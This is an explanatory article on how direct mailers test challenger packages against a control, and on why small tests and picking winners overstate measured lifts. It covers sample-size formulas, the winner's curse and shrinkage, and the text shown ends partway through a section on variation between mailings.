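# Testing a challenger against the control in direct mail, and whether repeated A/B selection inflates the measured effects of persuasive AI text

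## How does a mailer test a new package against the control?

Direct mail is advertising that a business, charity or publisher posts to named people in the hope of a response, such as an order, subscription, donation or phone call. Mailers can trace each response to the mailing that produced it, so for about a century they have chosen between competing pieces of writing by counting responses. They call everything in one mailing piece (envelope, letter, offer, order form) the package. The control is the package that has won so far, which the mailer keeps sending because it is profitable. A challenger is a new package intended to beat it. The mailer sends both to random parts of the same list and keeps whichever draws more responses.

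Marketers now do the same with emails, web pages and online advertisements, and usually call it A/B testing. Companies and researchers also pick the best of many versions of a text written by a language model, and they often report the winner's margin as the size of its effect. That margin is less reliable when the response count is noisy, and in direct mail the count is very noisy. The consultancy Bain & Company says response rates in direct marketing are usually less than 5% and often less than 0.5%, so a few dozen people can decide which of two packages wins.

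### One test from start to finish

LDMI, a fundraising agency, describes how it tests a new package for a charity that wants new donors. It rents at least five lists of likely givers, with 7,500 to 12,500 names from each, and runs them through a merge/purge, which removes duplicate names. This leaves 5,000 to 10,000 names on each list. The agency then randomly splits every list in half between the two packages. With five lists, each package goes to 12,500 to 25,000 people. A package and the people who receive it make up one arm of the test.

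The test depends on splitting the list at random. Some people on any list are generous, some have moved house and some throw away their post unopened, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. If chance alone decides who gets which package, the groups will contain about the same mix of people, so a large difference in replies has to come from the packages. Stephen Lett, a catalogue consultant writing in Total Retail, takes every nth name instead, splitting a file of 120,000 past buyers into three groups of 40,000 by counting off in threes. This isn't strictly random, but it works just as well if the order of the file is unrelated to the counting. Lett also warns against mailing each version to a different region, which saves postage but skews the result because a region is not a fair sample of the whole list.

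Next the mailer gives each version a key, a code that shows which package a reply came from. The copywriter Robert Bly, in *Why You Don't Want to Fail This Direct-Mail Test*, describes the simplest kind, a few letters and numbers in fine print in the corner of the reply card. Catalogue firms print the key in a coloured box on the back cover, and staff taking telephone orders ask callers to read it out. Canada Post lists newer kinds, including exclusive promotion codes, dedicated toll-free numbers and a separate web page for each recipient.

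The mailer sends both versions on the same day. Lee Garvey (2026), who founded the mailing company Click2Mail, gives the season as the reason. If the challenger arrived in December and the control in October, Christmas would account for part of the challenger's result. Garvey allows three to four weeks for replies, while the printing company Nahan says in *A Guide to Direct Mail Testing Today* that full results can take 60 to 90 days.

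Once the replies are in, the mailer calculates the response rate, the share of recipients who did what the sender wanted. A package sent to 25,000 people that brings 300 orders has a response rate of 1.2%. LDMI looks at this figure first and then at the average gift and the return on cost, because the package with more replies may bring in smaller gifts. A business would make the same check with cost per order, which is the cost of mailing one piece divided by the response rate. If the control costs 60 cents a piece and draws 1.0%, each order costs $60. A glossier challenger at 75 cents a piece has to draw 1.25% to match that.

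LDMI compares the costs of both packages at the quantities of a large mailing, because a short print run costs more per piece. It leaves out the fee for writing and design, which earlier mailings of the control covered long ago.

One of the agency's tests shows how much the result can depend on the measure used. LDMI reports that the control went to about 168,000 people and drew a 2.69% response, with an average gift of $23.09. A challenger with a larger, easier-to-read reply sheet went to about 19,000 people and drew 2.34%, with an average gift of $26.37. The agency was disappointed because it had hoped for a higher response rate. But response rate multiplied by average gift comes to 62.1 cents per piece mailed for the control and 61.7 cents for the challenger, almost the same before the extra cost of the larger sheet. Another challenger, which offered a premium to anyone who gave $100 or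 more, drew 2.47% with an average gift of $21.93. It raised about 54 cents per piece, so it trailed the control on both response rate and revenue per piece.

When a challenger wins, the company mails it to many more names in what is called the rollout. Bly's rule of thumb is to mail to no more than ten times the number of names in the test. Nahan recommends first repeating the test at a higher volume, partly because a bigger mailing may reach less promising people further down the list, and a winner can do worse with them than it did in the test.

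If the challenger wins, it becomes the new control, and later challengers are tested against it. LDMI once tested an emergency humanitarian appeal against a package with a prayer card that the recipient could keep, mailing each to about 27,900 people. The prayer card package drew a slightly higher response and a much larger average gift, and it remained the client's control for the next year. Nobody on the agency's team had expected the package that finally beat it to win.

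The control in a package test is the piece of mail that the new package competes against. Canada Post also uses "control group" for people who get no mail, whose orders show how many customers would have bought anyway.

### Hopkins and the keyed coupon

Claude Hopkins, an American copywriter, gave the classic account of the method in *Scientific Advertising* (1923). The book explains how advertisers had learned to trace replies, largely through coupons. A reader who wanted a sample or a booklet sent in the coupon, which showed the advertiser which advertisement had prompted the reply. One advertisement might bring many worthless inquiries and another a few good ones, so Hopkins based his final conclusions on cost per customer or cost per dollar of sale.

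Hopkins's best example is a man selling a five-dollar article by mail, whose advertisement brought replies at 85 cents each. Someone else submitted an advertisement they thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's advertisement brought replies at an average of 41 cents for two years. Hopkins asks the reader to consider the difference on 250,000 replies a year. The 41-cent advertisement would save $110,000 a year over the 85-cent one, while the $14.20 advertisement would cost more than $3.5 million. Hopkins says that selling by mail soon cures a man of conceit, because he finds his judgement wrong "often nine times in ten".

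The tests were not randomised in the modern sense. The three advertisements seem to have run one after another, so some of the gap between them may have come from the season or the publication. That hardly matters when the difference in cost is thirty-five-fold, but it would matter a great deal if the difference were a tenth.

Hopkins wrote that when one method kept winning, it became a fixed principle, and he held that advertisers who wanted the greatest success needed laws "as immutable as the law of gravitation". He was just as sure that the averages advertisers found in a small trial would apply at scale, writing that "those averages always hold". He describes a magazine publisher who, before sending out five million letters, might try twenty-five different ones on a thousand prospects each and then use the letter that paid best. Apart from the tracking technology, a modern mailer would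 recognise the whole procedure. But a thousand prospects per letter may be too few to tell twenty-five letters apart.

### The letter that lasted 28 years

The most famous control sold subscriptions to The Wall Street Journal. Martin Conroy, a New York advertising man, wrote it in the mid-1970s. His letter opens with two young men who graduate from the same college and return for their twenty-fifth reunion. They are still much alike and work for the same manufacturing company, but one manages a small department and the other is the company's president. According to the letter, the difference is knowledge and how each man used it. The package was plain, with a small envelope printed in black, a two-page letter and an order card. In the 1991 version, a year's subscription cost $99, a saving of $30.

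The direct-mail archivist Denny Hatch (2019), in *The Most Successful Advertisement in the History of the World!*, reprints the letter along with Conroy's obituary from The New York Times. According to the obituary, the letter was in continuous use, with minor variations, from 1975 to 2003, and the Journal kept no statistics on how well it worked. The figures people quote for its revenue, $1 billion or $2 billion, come from Hatch. In 1991 he telephoned the paper's circulation manager and proposed some round numbers: a million mail-order subscribers, $100 a year each, 18 years, and 55% of subscribers won by this letter. The manager agreed that each was about right, and multiplying them gives $990 million. For the 12 years to 2003, Hatch added another billion, on the assumption that the paper had raised its prices. At the old rate, those years would have added about $660 million.

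So the two billion figure is one writer's estimate, based on a handful of guesses. It is also the wrong measure of a control, because it is a total, and the Journal would have sold many of those subscriptions with its second-best letter. The letter's survival is better evidence. Hatch says that the paper paid scores of freelance writers and agencies to beat it, and that it was rumoured to lose a test now and then but kept turning up in his archive. A later keeper of the archive, commenting under Hatch's article, reports that a bare-bones voucher package finally displaced it and lasted about two years. That is a strong record for Conroy's letter, but without the test results nobody can tell whether it beat its challengers by 50% or by 5%.

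### How much of a response rate is luck

Suppose that a package has a true response rate of 1%, meaning that if the company could mail it to everyone on an enormous list, one person in a hundred would order. The company mails it to 10,000 people drawn at random. It should get 100 orders, but another draw of 10,000 names would hold slightly more or slightly fewer of the people inclined to buy. The standard error is the typical distance between the rate a mailer measures and the true rate, as far as it comes from the luck of who was in the sample. For a response rate *p* measured on *n* people it is

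standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is 0.000995, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which is ten orders. Roughly 95 samples in 100 fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the mailing will usually bring between 80 and 120 orders.

A comparison between two packages is even less certain, because chance affects both results. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(10² + 10²), or about 14 orders. If a mailer sends the same package to two groups of 10,000 people, the order counts will differ by 28 or more about one time in twenty. A challenger that is truly 20% better would lead by only 20 orders on average.

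At response rates this low, the standard error of a count of orders is close to the square root of the count. A hundred orders are uncertain by about 10, or 10%, and a thousand by about 32, or 3%. Hopkins wrote that an advertiser who knows what a thousand *customers* cost knows almost exactly what a million will cost, which is fair as far as sampling error goes. But his publisher mailed each letter to a thousand *prospects*. At a 1% response rate, each letter would bring about ten orders, and chance could easily produce anything from four to sixteen.

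How many pieces, then, does a proper test need? The usual answer starts from two tolerances. The 5% significance level means that if the packages are equally good, the test will wrongly declare a difference only one time in twenty. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the customary target is 80%, so that the test misses such a difference one time in five. Select Statistics, a British consultancy, gives the formula for the number of people in each arm:

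*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a control at 1.0% and a challenger at 1.2%, the bracket is 0.0218 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so *n* is about 43,000 pieces per version. For 1.0% against 1.1%, it is about 163,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the test size because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A lower base response rate also requires a larger test. Detecting the same 20% relative improvement from a base of 0.5% takes about 86,000 pieces per version.

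At the price of about 60 cents that Garvey quotes for a small postcard, a test with two arms of 43,000 costs about $52,000, and one with two arms of 163,000 costs nearly $200,000. Sales from the test pieces recover some of that money, but many mailers do not have 326,000 suitable names.

### What the trade mails instead

Trade recommendations are far below these figures. Garvey suggests 200 to 500 pieces as a practical start. At a response rate of 2 to 3%, mailing 500 pieces per version brings 10 to 15 replies to each version, which he calls "directional data, not statistical certainty". Bly considers 14 responses per version fairly reliable. In a Total Retail column, the firm McIntyre Direct sets the minimum at 50 orders per group and warns that results based on fewer orders may not repeat. Canada Post recommends at least 250 responses but doesn't say whether that is per version or for the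 whole test.

The same power formula can be solved for the smallest true lead that each of these tests could be expected to detect. The table assumes the control has a 1% response rate.

| Control orders expected | Pieces per version | True lead that the test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,400 | about 135% |
| 50 | 5,000 | about 65% |
| 250 | 25,000 | about 27% |
| 430 | 43,000 | 20% |
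| 1,630 | 163,000 | 10% |

The top row is rough because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails when the counts are small. Even so, with 14 orders per version, a mailer can reliably spot a challenger that more than doubles the response, but not one that improves it by much less.

Garvey's advice isn't foolish on these terms. He says that if one version brings three times the responses of the other, the mailer has the answer, and the arithmetic bears him out: between two equally good packages, a split of 15 to 5 or worse turns up only about one time in 25. A split of 15 to 10 is another story. Equal packages produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten, and a hopeful mailer could easily read it as one version pulling ahead. (Garvey's company sells small mailings, so the advice also suits his business.)

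Lett's rule is harder to defend. He likes at least 10,000 names per arm and wants a difference of at least 5% in revenue per catalogue before he treats a result as real. At a 2% response rate, 10,000 catalogues bring 200 orders, and the standard error of the difference between two such arms is about 20 orders, or 10%. Two identical catalogues would thus differ by more than 5% in orders most of the time. Revenue is noisier still, because some customers spend far more than others. In practice, Lett guards against this by testing again and staying with the control if the second difference is also slight.

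Nahan's guide uses 80,000 pieces per version in its examples. Even a test that large would reliably detect a new package's lead only if its response rate were about 14% higher than the control's, or roughly 1.14% against 1%. Nahan acknowledges that many winning formats win by tiny percentages, and that companies invest substantially based on those wins.

### Lund's twelve cells

The most careful defence of small tests comes from H. Neil Lund, an actuary who sold insurance by post. His article in NewsDirect's *Pragmatic Testing* (2000), first published in the newsletter in the winter of 1993–94, gives three rules for mailers who cannot afford the textbook sample. The rules are to base decisions on at least 50 responses, to roll out to no more than five times the size of the test (half of what Bly allows), and to use small tests only to look for large differences, since a gap as small as 50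 responses against 51 should not be trusted.

Lund then shows how a mailer can get more from a small test by pooling results. The mailer tests four packages on three lists at once, dividing 18,000 names into twelve cells of about 1,500. No cell brings in more than 28 orders. But each package went to all three lists, so its total comes from 4,500 people, and each list's total comes from 6,000.

| Package | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Total orders | Response rate |
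|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 22 | 56 | 1.24% |
| B | 24 | 15 | 28 | 67 | 1.49% |
| C | 26 | 19 | 25 | 70 | 1.56% |
| D | 13 | 10 | 18 | 41 | 0.91% |
| All | 83 | 58 | 93 | 234 | 1.30% |

From these numbers, Lund picks out B and C as the stronger packages and list 2 as the weakest list. He adds that small differences call for caution, but he does not test any of them. The square-root shortcut makes this easy. C leads D by 29 orders, and the standard error of that gap is √(70 + 41), about 10.5, so the lead is 2.8 standard errors. B leads D by 2.5 standard errors. Both leads exceed the usual threshold of about two.

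Packages B and C drew 11 and 14 more orders than package A, respectively, with a standard error of about 11 for each difference. Chance alone would typically produce gaps of this size, so the table doesn't establish that B or C is better than A. A doesn't clearly beat D either, since its lead of 15 orders is only 1.5 standard errors. D's total of 41 orders is also below Lund's own minimum of 50.

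Four packages make six possible pairs, so comparing every pair gives a mailer six chances to mistake a random difference for a real one. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six. C's lead over D is still significant at the stricter threshold, but B's lead over D narrowly misses it.

The conclusion about the lists is better supported. If all three were equally good, totals as uneven as 83, 58 and 93 would occur only about 15 times in 1,000. The table gives a mailer good reason to drop package D and list 2, but package A, which Lund's reading suggests dropping, could be the best of the four.

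Pooling can go much further when a mailer tests several features at once. *Using a Fractional Factorial Design to Increase Direct Mail Response* (Ledolter and Swersey, 2006) describes an experiment at Mother Jones magazine that varied seven features of a mailing together, where the traditional test changes one at a time. Seven features with two settings each make 128 possible packages. The experiment used 16 of them, chosen so that each setting of each feature appeared in eight. Every piece mailed then counts towards all seven comparisons, but some combined effects of two or more features become hard to tell apart.

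### The case for small tests

Feit and Berman (2018) argue in *Test & Roll* that the textbook sample size is designed for the wrong goal, at least when a company only wants to make money from a finite list. A significance test guards against declaring a difference where there is none, but that mistake costs the mailer nothing, because two equally good packages will earn the same from the rest of the list. The costly mistakes are to roll out a much worse package, which even a small test will usually prevent, and to use so many names for testing that few are left to receive the winner.

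They work out the test size that balances these costs. Call the size of the list *N*, the person-to-person variation in response *s*, and the true spread σ, meaning how much packages of this kind really differ from one another. If the company has no reason beforehand to favour either version, the most profitable number of people in each arm is

*n* = √( (*N*/4)(*s*/σ)² + (¾(*s*/σ)²)² ) − ¾(*s*/σ)²

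Feit and Berman's website example has 100,000 visitors and a spread estimated from 2,101 past experiments, and this method gives a test of 2,284 people per version. A conventional test for a 2% improvement would need 18,468. The small test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the large one, but it yields 476 more clicks in all because many more visitors see the winning page. The result is similar for a retailer deciding whether to mail a catalogue to 100,000 customers. Feit and Berman would test on 2,472 of them rather than 23,818, and they expect sales of $3.46 million instead of $3.29 million.

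The formula also applies to the mailer whose control gets a 1% response. If the list has 500,000 names and packages typically differ from their average by a tenth of a percentage point, the most profitable test has about 28,500 pieces per version, far fewer than the 163,000 that a conventional test for such a difference requires. Feit and Berman warn that their approximation is too low when response is under 5%, so the best size is somewhat larger, and well above 500 postcards. A mailer who tests at this size will roll out the worse package about one time in six, but this does little harm because the two packages are nearly equal in most of those cases.

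Feit and Berman find that when a company knows its old version well and the new one hardly at all, the new one should get the larger test group, because there is more to learn about it. The trade usually does the reverse. Canada Post, for example, recommends sending the proven package to 80% of the names and the challenger to 20%. For the same total number of names, an 80/20 split makes the standard error of the difference a quarter larger than an even split would, but it is safer, because only a fifth of the names receive a package that might flop.

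These arguments support using small tests to choose between packages. A mailer who rolls out the leader after testing 28,500 pieces per version is making a sensible bet. But the standard error of the difference in that test is about 0.08 percentage points, nearly as large as the differences the mailer is looking for, so the winner's measured lead will, on average, overstate its true lead.

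## Why does a winner's measured lead overstate its true lead?

A package's measured response rate is its true rate plus an error due to chance in who was sampled. Over many tests of the same package, these errors average out to zero. Among winning results alone, they average above zero, because a package is more likely to win when chance raises its measured rate.

As a simplified case, suppose two packages would each truly bring 100 orders from 10,000 pieces, and chance is equally likely to add ten orders to each count or take ten away. Four results are equally likely: 110 and 110, 110 and 90, 90 and 110, or 90 and 90. The higher figure is 110 in three of them and 90 in the fourth, so it averages 105. A mailer who records the leader's result will therefore count five orders too many on average, although neither count is biased on its own. The lower figure averages 95, so the measured lead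 averages ten orders when the true lead is zero.

Real sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve. With such errors, the winner of two equally effective packages averages 105.6 orders and leads by about 11.

The packages don't have to be equal. Write μ for a version's true rate and μ̂ for its measured rate, and let E stand for the average over many repetitions of the test. Then for any number of versions *k*,

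E[ max(μ̂₁, …, μ̂ₖ) ] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₖ)

The highest measured rate is always at least as high as the measured rate of the truly best version, which averages out to that version's true rate. So the highest measured rate must average at least the best true rate. This average equals the best true rate only if the truly best version has the highest measured rate every time. That happens when there is no sampling error, when the error moves every version by the same amount, or when the true gaps are too wide for chance to reverse.

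Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis. They showed that a company that estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The related term "winner's curse" comes up when contractors bid for a job. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost, and so is likely to lose money on the contract. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that the two problems have a similar mathematical structure, and researchers who study A/B tests now mostly say "winner's curse" for both. Gelman also points out that the mistake is in believing the winner's estimate, not necessarily in choosing that option.

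### More versions, more luck

The best of ten results will usually have had more luck than the best of two. If *k* versions are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, the winner's average overstatement, in standard errors of one version, is

*k* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below *x*. The formula covers the cases where each of the *k* versions wins and the other *k* − 1 fall below it. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives values for large *k*, including the last two rows of this table. The right-hand column applies the result to packages that each truly bring 100 orders from 10,000 pieces, where one standard error is about ten orders.

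| Equal versions tested | Winner's average overstatement, in standard errors | Orders the winner would show, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 106 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 108 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 112 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 115 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 119 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 122 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 130 |

The overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly as the number of versions increases, reaching only 3.85 standard errors with 10,000 equally effective versions. A popular approximation is the square root of 2 ln *k*, where *k* is the number of versions. For 50 versions it gives 2.80 standard errors, but the correct value is 2.25. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it unless *k* is enormous.

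A mailer who tests more versions usually has fewer names for each, which increases the overstatement further. Suppose a list has 100,000 names and every package has a true response rate of 1%. If the mailer splits the list equally between two packages, each gets 50,000 names, and the winner's measured rate comes out about 2.5% too high in relative terms. With twenty packages, each gets 5,000 names, and the winner's measured rate comes out about 26% too high.

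Hopkins's magazine publisher was in a worse position, with 25 letters each tested on only a thousand prospects. If every letter had a true response rate of 1%, the best would typically get 16 or 17 orders instead of ten. The publisher would then have sent five million letters expecting about 60 to 70% more orders than they would bring in.

Versions usually differ, which reduces the bias because the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were equally spaced. When the values were identical, the chosen option's true value fell short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. With steps of one standard error between them, the shortfall was still 0.54, although the best option won 73% of the time. It fell to 0.21 with steps of two standard errors and 0.07 with steps of three, so options have to be two or three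 standard errors apart before the bias becomes minor. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). A mistake in the simulation had made the original paper's figures much lower, including 0.22 instead of 0.54 for steps of one standard error.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

When the packages differ, the winner may not be the best one, so "too high" can mean two things. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities:

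- The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured rate minus the winner's own true rate.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's measured rate minus the true rate of the best version in the test.
- Regret is the best version's true rate minus the winner's true rate, which is what the mailer loses by picking the wrong one.

The measured rate cancels when one curse is subtracted from the other, leaving

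selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

The next table shows this for a test that mails 10,000 pieces of the control and 10,000 of the challenger. The control's true rate is 100 orders per 10,000 pieces, and the mailer always keeps whichever version brought more orders. All figures are averages, in orders per 10,000 pieces.

| Challenger's true orders | Selective winner's curse | Global winner's curse | Regret |
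|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| 110 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 130 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 150 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A mailer forecasting orders from the rollout needs to know the selective curse, because the rollout will use the package that won. The global curse matters to someone asking how well the best tested version could do. In the second row, the global curse is less than half the selective curse, so a researcher who reports only the global figure makes the forecast look better than it is.

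Regret behaves quite differently from either bias. It equals the true gap multiplied by the chance of picking the wrong package, or

regret = *d* × Φ(−*d*/*s*)

where *d* is the true gap and *s* is the standard error of the measured difference. When the packages are equal, regret is zero because there is no wrong choice, yet both biases are at their largest. When the gap is wide, regret is close to zero because the better package nearly always wins. In between, it never exceeds about 0.17 standard errors of the difference, which is 2.4 orders here. A mailer can thus do well for years by picking winners from small tests and still be wrong about how much each of them gained.

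The averages in the second row combine wins by the better package with wins by the worse one. The challenger, which truly brings 110 orders, wins 76% of the time. A formula from Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, gives the bias separately for each winner. On average, the winner's count is about 3 orders too high when the challenger wins and about 9 too high when the control wins, because the worse package needs more luck to come out ahead.

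These errors are in one package's count, and the error in the lead over the losing package is larger, as it was in the simplified case. Across all repetitions of this test, the winner's measured lead averages 14 orders. Its true lead averages only 5, because the winner is truly ten orders better when the challenger wins and ten worse when the control wins. If the mailer picks the best of several challengers and compares it with a control that wasn't part of that selection, the selection biases only the winner's count.

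### What a significance threshold adds

Many companies declare a winner only if its lead is statistically significant. This protects them from switching packages for no reason, but it further inflates the measured leads of declared winners because small leads are excluded.

In the same test, 10,000 pieces go out for a control with a true response rate of 1.0% and 10,000 for a challenger with a true rate of 1.1%. The standard error of the difference is 0.144 percentage points. The usual rule requires a lead of more than 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.28 points, or 28 orders. The challenger's true lead is ten orders, so chance must add at least 18 more for it to pass. Any lead that passes is therefore at least 2.8 times the true lead.

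Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives the formula for the average. If *d* is the true lead, *s* its standard error and *c* the lead needed to win, then

average winning lead = *d* + *s* × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*c* − *d*)/*s*

The bottom of the fraction, 1 − Φ(*a*), is the challenger's chance of winning. Here *a* is 1.27, so that chance is 10.3%. The top is 0.179, so the fraction is about 1.74, and the challenger's average measured lead when it wins is 0.10 + 0.144 × 1.74, or 0.35 points. That is three and a half times the true lead, so the mailer would on average announce a 35% improvement from a package that is 10% better.

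If the two packages perform identically, at 1.0% each, the challenger still passes the threshold one time in 40, with an average lead of 0.33 points when it does. A challenger that is truly 10% better wins by almost the same average lead, so the mailer can learn very little from the size of a significant lead in this test about whether the challenger is 10% better or no better.

A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. At the 1% significance level, the challenger with a true lead of 0.10 points would win only 3% of the time, with an average measured lead of 0.43 points. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that, in general, the bias in significant results rises with the standard error and the threshold, and falls as the true effect grows. They also proved that when a test's power is 50% or less, the usual 95%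 confidence interval contains the true effect in less than 95% of significant results. In the 10,000-piece test at the ordinary 5% level, the interval misses the true lead in about a quarter of the challenger's wins.

Larger samples are the simplest remedy for this overstatement. The true rates in this table are again 1.0% and 1.1%, so an accurate average lead would be 0.10 percentage points.

| Pieces per version | Lead needed to win | How often the challenger wins | Average winning lead |
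|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 points | 10% | 0.35 points |
| 43,000 | 0.14 points | 30% | 0.18 points |
| 163,000 | 0.07 points | 80% | 0.11 points |
| 500,000 | 0.04 points | nearly always | 0.10 points |

At the textbook sample size of 163,000, the exaggeration is about an eighth of the true lead, and at half a million it is negligible. A large true difference also reduces the exaggeration. The bias is serious when samples are small and many similar versions compete, as is usual once a company has found a good control and is looking for small improvements.

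Medicine has the best data on how common underpowered tests are. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected results from 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated that the median trial had a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect. A significant result from a trial with that power overstates the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average, close to the figure for the 10,000-piece mailing.

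The exaggeration is even worse at lower power. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. A direct mail test would have similar power if it sent 10,000 pieces per version and the challenger was only about 3% better than the control.

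An inflated result can also make the test meant to confirm it too small. The same guide describes researchers who use an exaggerated effect to decide how many patients the next trial needs, recruit too few, and conclude that the treatment has failed. A mailer who believes the lead is 0.35 points would calculate that a retest needs about 15,000 pieces per version. If the true lead is 0.10 points, that retest has a 13% chance of confirming it, and the mailer may throw out the better package.

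Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, describe an extreme case from GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B tests as case studies. The old version of a web page had 82 visitors and 3 conversions (visitors who took the desired action). The new version had 75 visitors and 12 conversions. The site reported a lift of 337%, with a *p*-value of 0.009 and "observed power" of 97%. Observed power is calculated as if the measured lead were the true one, so an inflated lead makes the test look more powerful than it was. Kohavi and colleagues put the power before the experiment at about 3%. They had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a change improve conversions by anything near 337%. They calculated that a significant result at such low power would be a false alarm 63% of the time, even if a third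 of the ideas that companies test really work. After their feedback, the site added that the experiment was underpowered and suggested repeating it.

### How much of a lead to believe

A mailer who knows how much packages usually differ can estimate how much of a measured lead is real. Measured leads vary from test to test partly because some challengers are truly better than others and partly because of chance. If the two sources are independent, their squared sizes add up. The share of the total that comes from true differences is also the share of a measured lead that the mailer should expect to keep:

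share to keep = true spread² / (true spread² + standard error²)

Multiplying a measured lead by this share is called shrinkage. Suppose true leads over the control are centred on zero with a spread of 0.05 percentage points, and the standard error of a measured lead is 0.10 points, as in a test of about 20,000 pieces per version at a 1% response rate. The share is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or one fifth, so a measured lead of 0.30 points suggests a true lead of 0.06. If the spread of true leads were 0.10 points, the share would be one half, and if it were 0.20 points, four fifths.

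Van Zwet and Cator explain that an unbiased measurement can still need correcting, depending on what is held fixed. If a mailer tests one package over and over, its measured leads average out to the true lead. But if the mailer gathers all the packages that ever showed a lead of 0.30 points, their true leads average less than 0.30, because more of them were helped by luck than hurt by it. A mailer with one result knows the measured lead but not the true one, so the second case applies.

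New challengers may be worse than the control on average, because a control that has beaten many rivals is hard to improve on. In that case, the estimate of a challenger's true lead moves towards the challengers' average instead of towards zero. If challengers typically fall 0.05 points short of the control, then a measured lead of 0.20 points in the example above gives an expected true lead of one fifth of 0.20 minus four fifths of 0.05, which is zero, even though the measured lead is two standard errors and statistically significant.

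Smith and Winkler proposed a correction of this kind in 2006 and called it "disciplined skepticism". Its weakness is that the mailer has to estimate the true spread from other tests. Feit and Berman estimated it from 30 of their catalogue retailer's earlier experiments. Even the order totals of Lund's four packages allow a rough estimate. Their variance is 172, and chance alone would produce about 58, so about two thirds of the variation looks real. Package C's 70 orders were 11.5 above the average, and keeping two thirds of that difference gives a forecast of about 66. Four packages are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but 66 is still a more sensible forecast than 70.

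With the right spread, the mailer needs no further correction for having picked the winner, because the formula already allows for luck in every result. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in the Meta paper *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, add that this reasoning works for a series of different ideas, each tested and then kept or dropped. It fails if a company tests one idea several times and counts only the tests the idea passed.

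They also warn that a uniform rule reduces the largest results by the most, including real breakthroughs. A package that doubled a 1% response rate would have a lead of ten standard errors in the 20,000-piece test, and the one-fifth rule would cut it to a 20% improvement. Chance almost never produces a lead that large, so a mailer who saw one should question the assumed spread before the package.

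## Do winners do worse once they are put to use?

Mailers expect a winning mailing list to do worse in the rollout than in the test. Susan McIntyre, a catalogue consultant, writes in Total Retail's *Three Mini-Rules of Thumb*, "List rollouts never perform as well as list tests." If a list draws 2% in a test, McIntyre advises planning for perhaps 1.75% or less from the rest of the names. Brokers and careful cataloguers have long known this, but many newcomers refuse to believe it until they see their own results.

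McIntyre considers two explanations for why mailing lists do worse in the rollout than in the test. List managers may supply better names for the test so that the client orders more, or perhaps all lists are about average and the ones that tested well were lucky. McIntyre finds luck more plausible. If that is right, lists that tested badly should improve when mailed again, but no cataloguer will pay for a big mailing to a list that has just failed.

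Luck would produce regression to the mean, the tendency for a less extreme measurement to follow an extreme one. This can happen even if some lists really are better than others. Suppose the lists average 1.5%, and real differences account for half the variance in their test results. A list that tested at 2% should then keep half of its half-point lead over the average, which gives a forecast of 1.75%, the same as McIntyre's.

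### Two cataloguers who trusted small tests

One of McIntyre's clients wanted to grow fast, so he tested as many lists as he could by renting only a few names from each, then rolled out to the best ones. According to Total Retail, there seemed to be no correlation between the tests and the rollouts. Lists that were strong in the test turned out weak in the rollout, and vice versa. Each list had brought in between 10 and 30 orders in the test, and McIntyre concludes that the client's winners were "a purely random group of lists".

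If every list would bring 20 orders on average, the square-root shortcut gives a standard error of about 4.5 orders, and 95% of the counts would fall between about 11 and 29. So if the cataloguer mailed about the same number of pieces to each list, equally good lists could have produced almost the whole range of his results.

The other case, also in Total Retail, fits the pattern less well. A seller of luxury goods planned a year's mailings around small list tests, with order counts such as 14, 35, 40 and 19. McIntyre warned that the numbers were too small, but the company went ahead and got drastically different results. However, if those four lists were equally good and received equal quantities, chance would produce a spread that wide less than once in 1,000 tries. Some of the differences were probably real at the time of the test, so something besides sampling luck may have changed before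 the rollout.

### When the response rate itself moves

Blattberg (1987), in *A New Theory of Direct Market Testing*, argues that rollouts disappoint partly because response rates vary more than the standard binomial model predicts. The standard error formula is based on that model and accounts only for chance differences in who is sampled. But a rival's offer, slow postal delivery or a week of bad news can raise or lower the response of a whole mailing at once.

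A simple model adds this movement to the sampling error:

total error = √( sampling error² + variation between mailings² )

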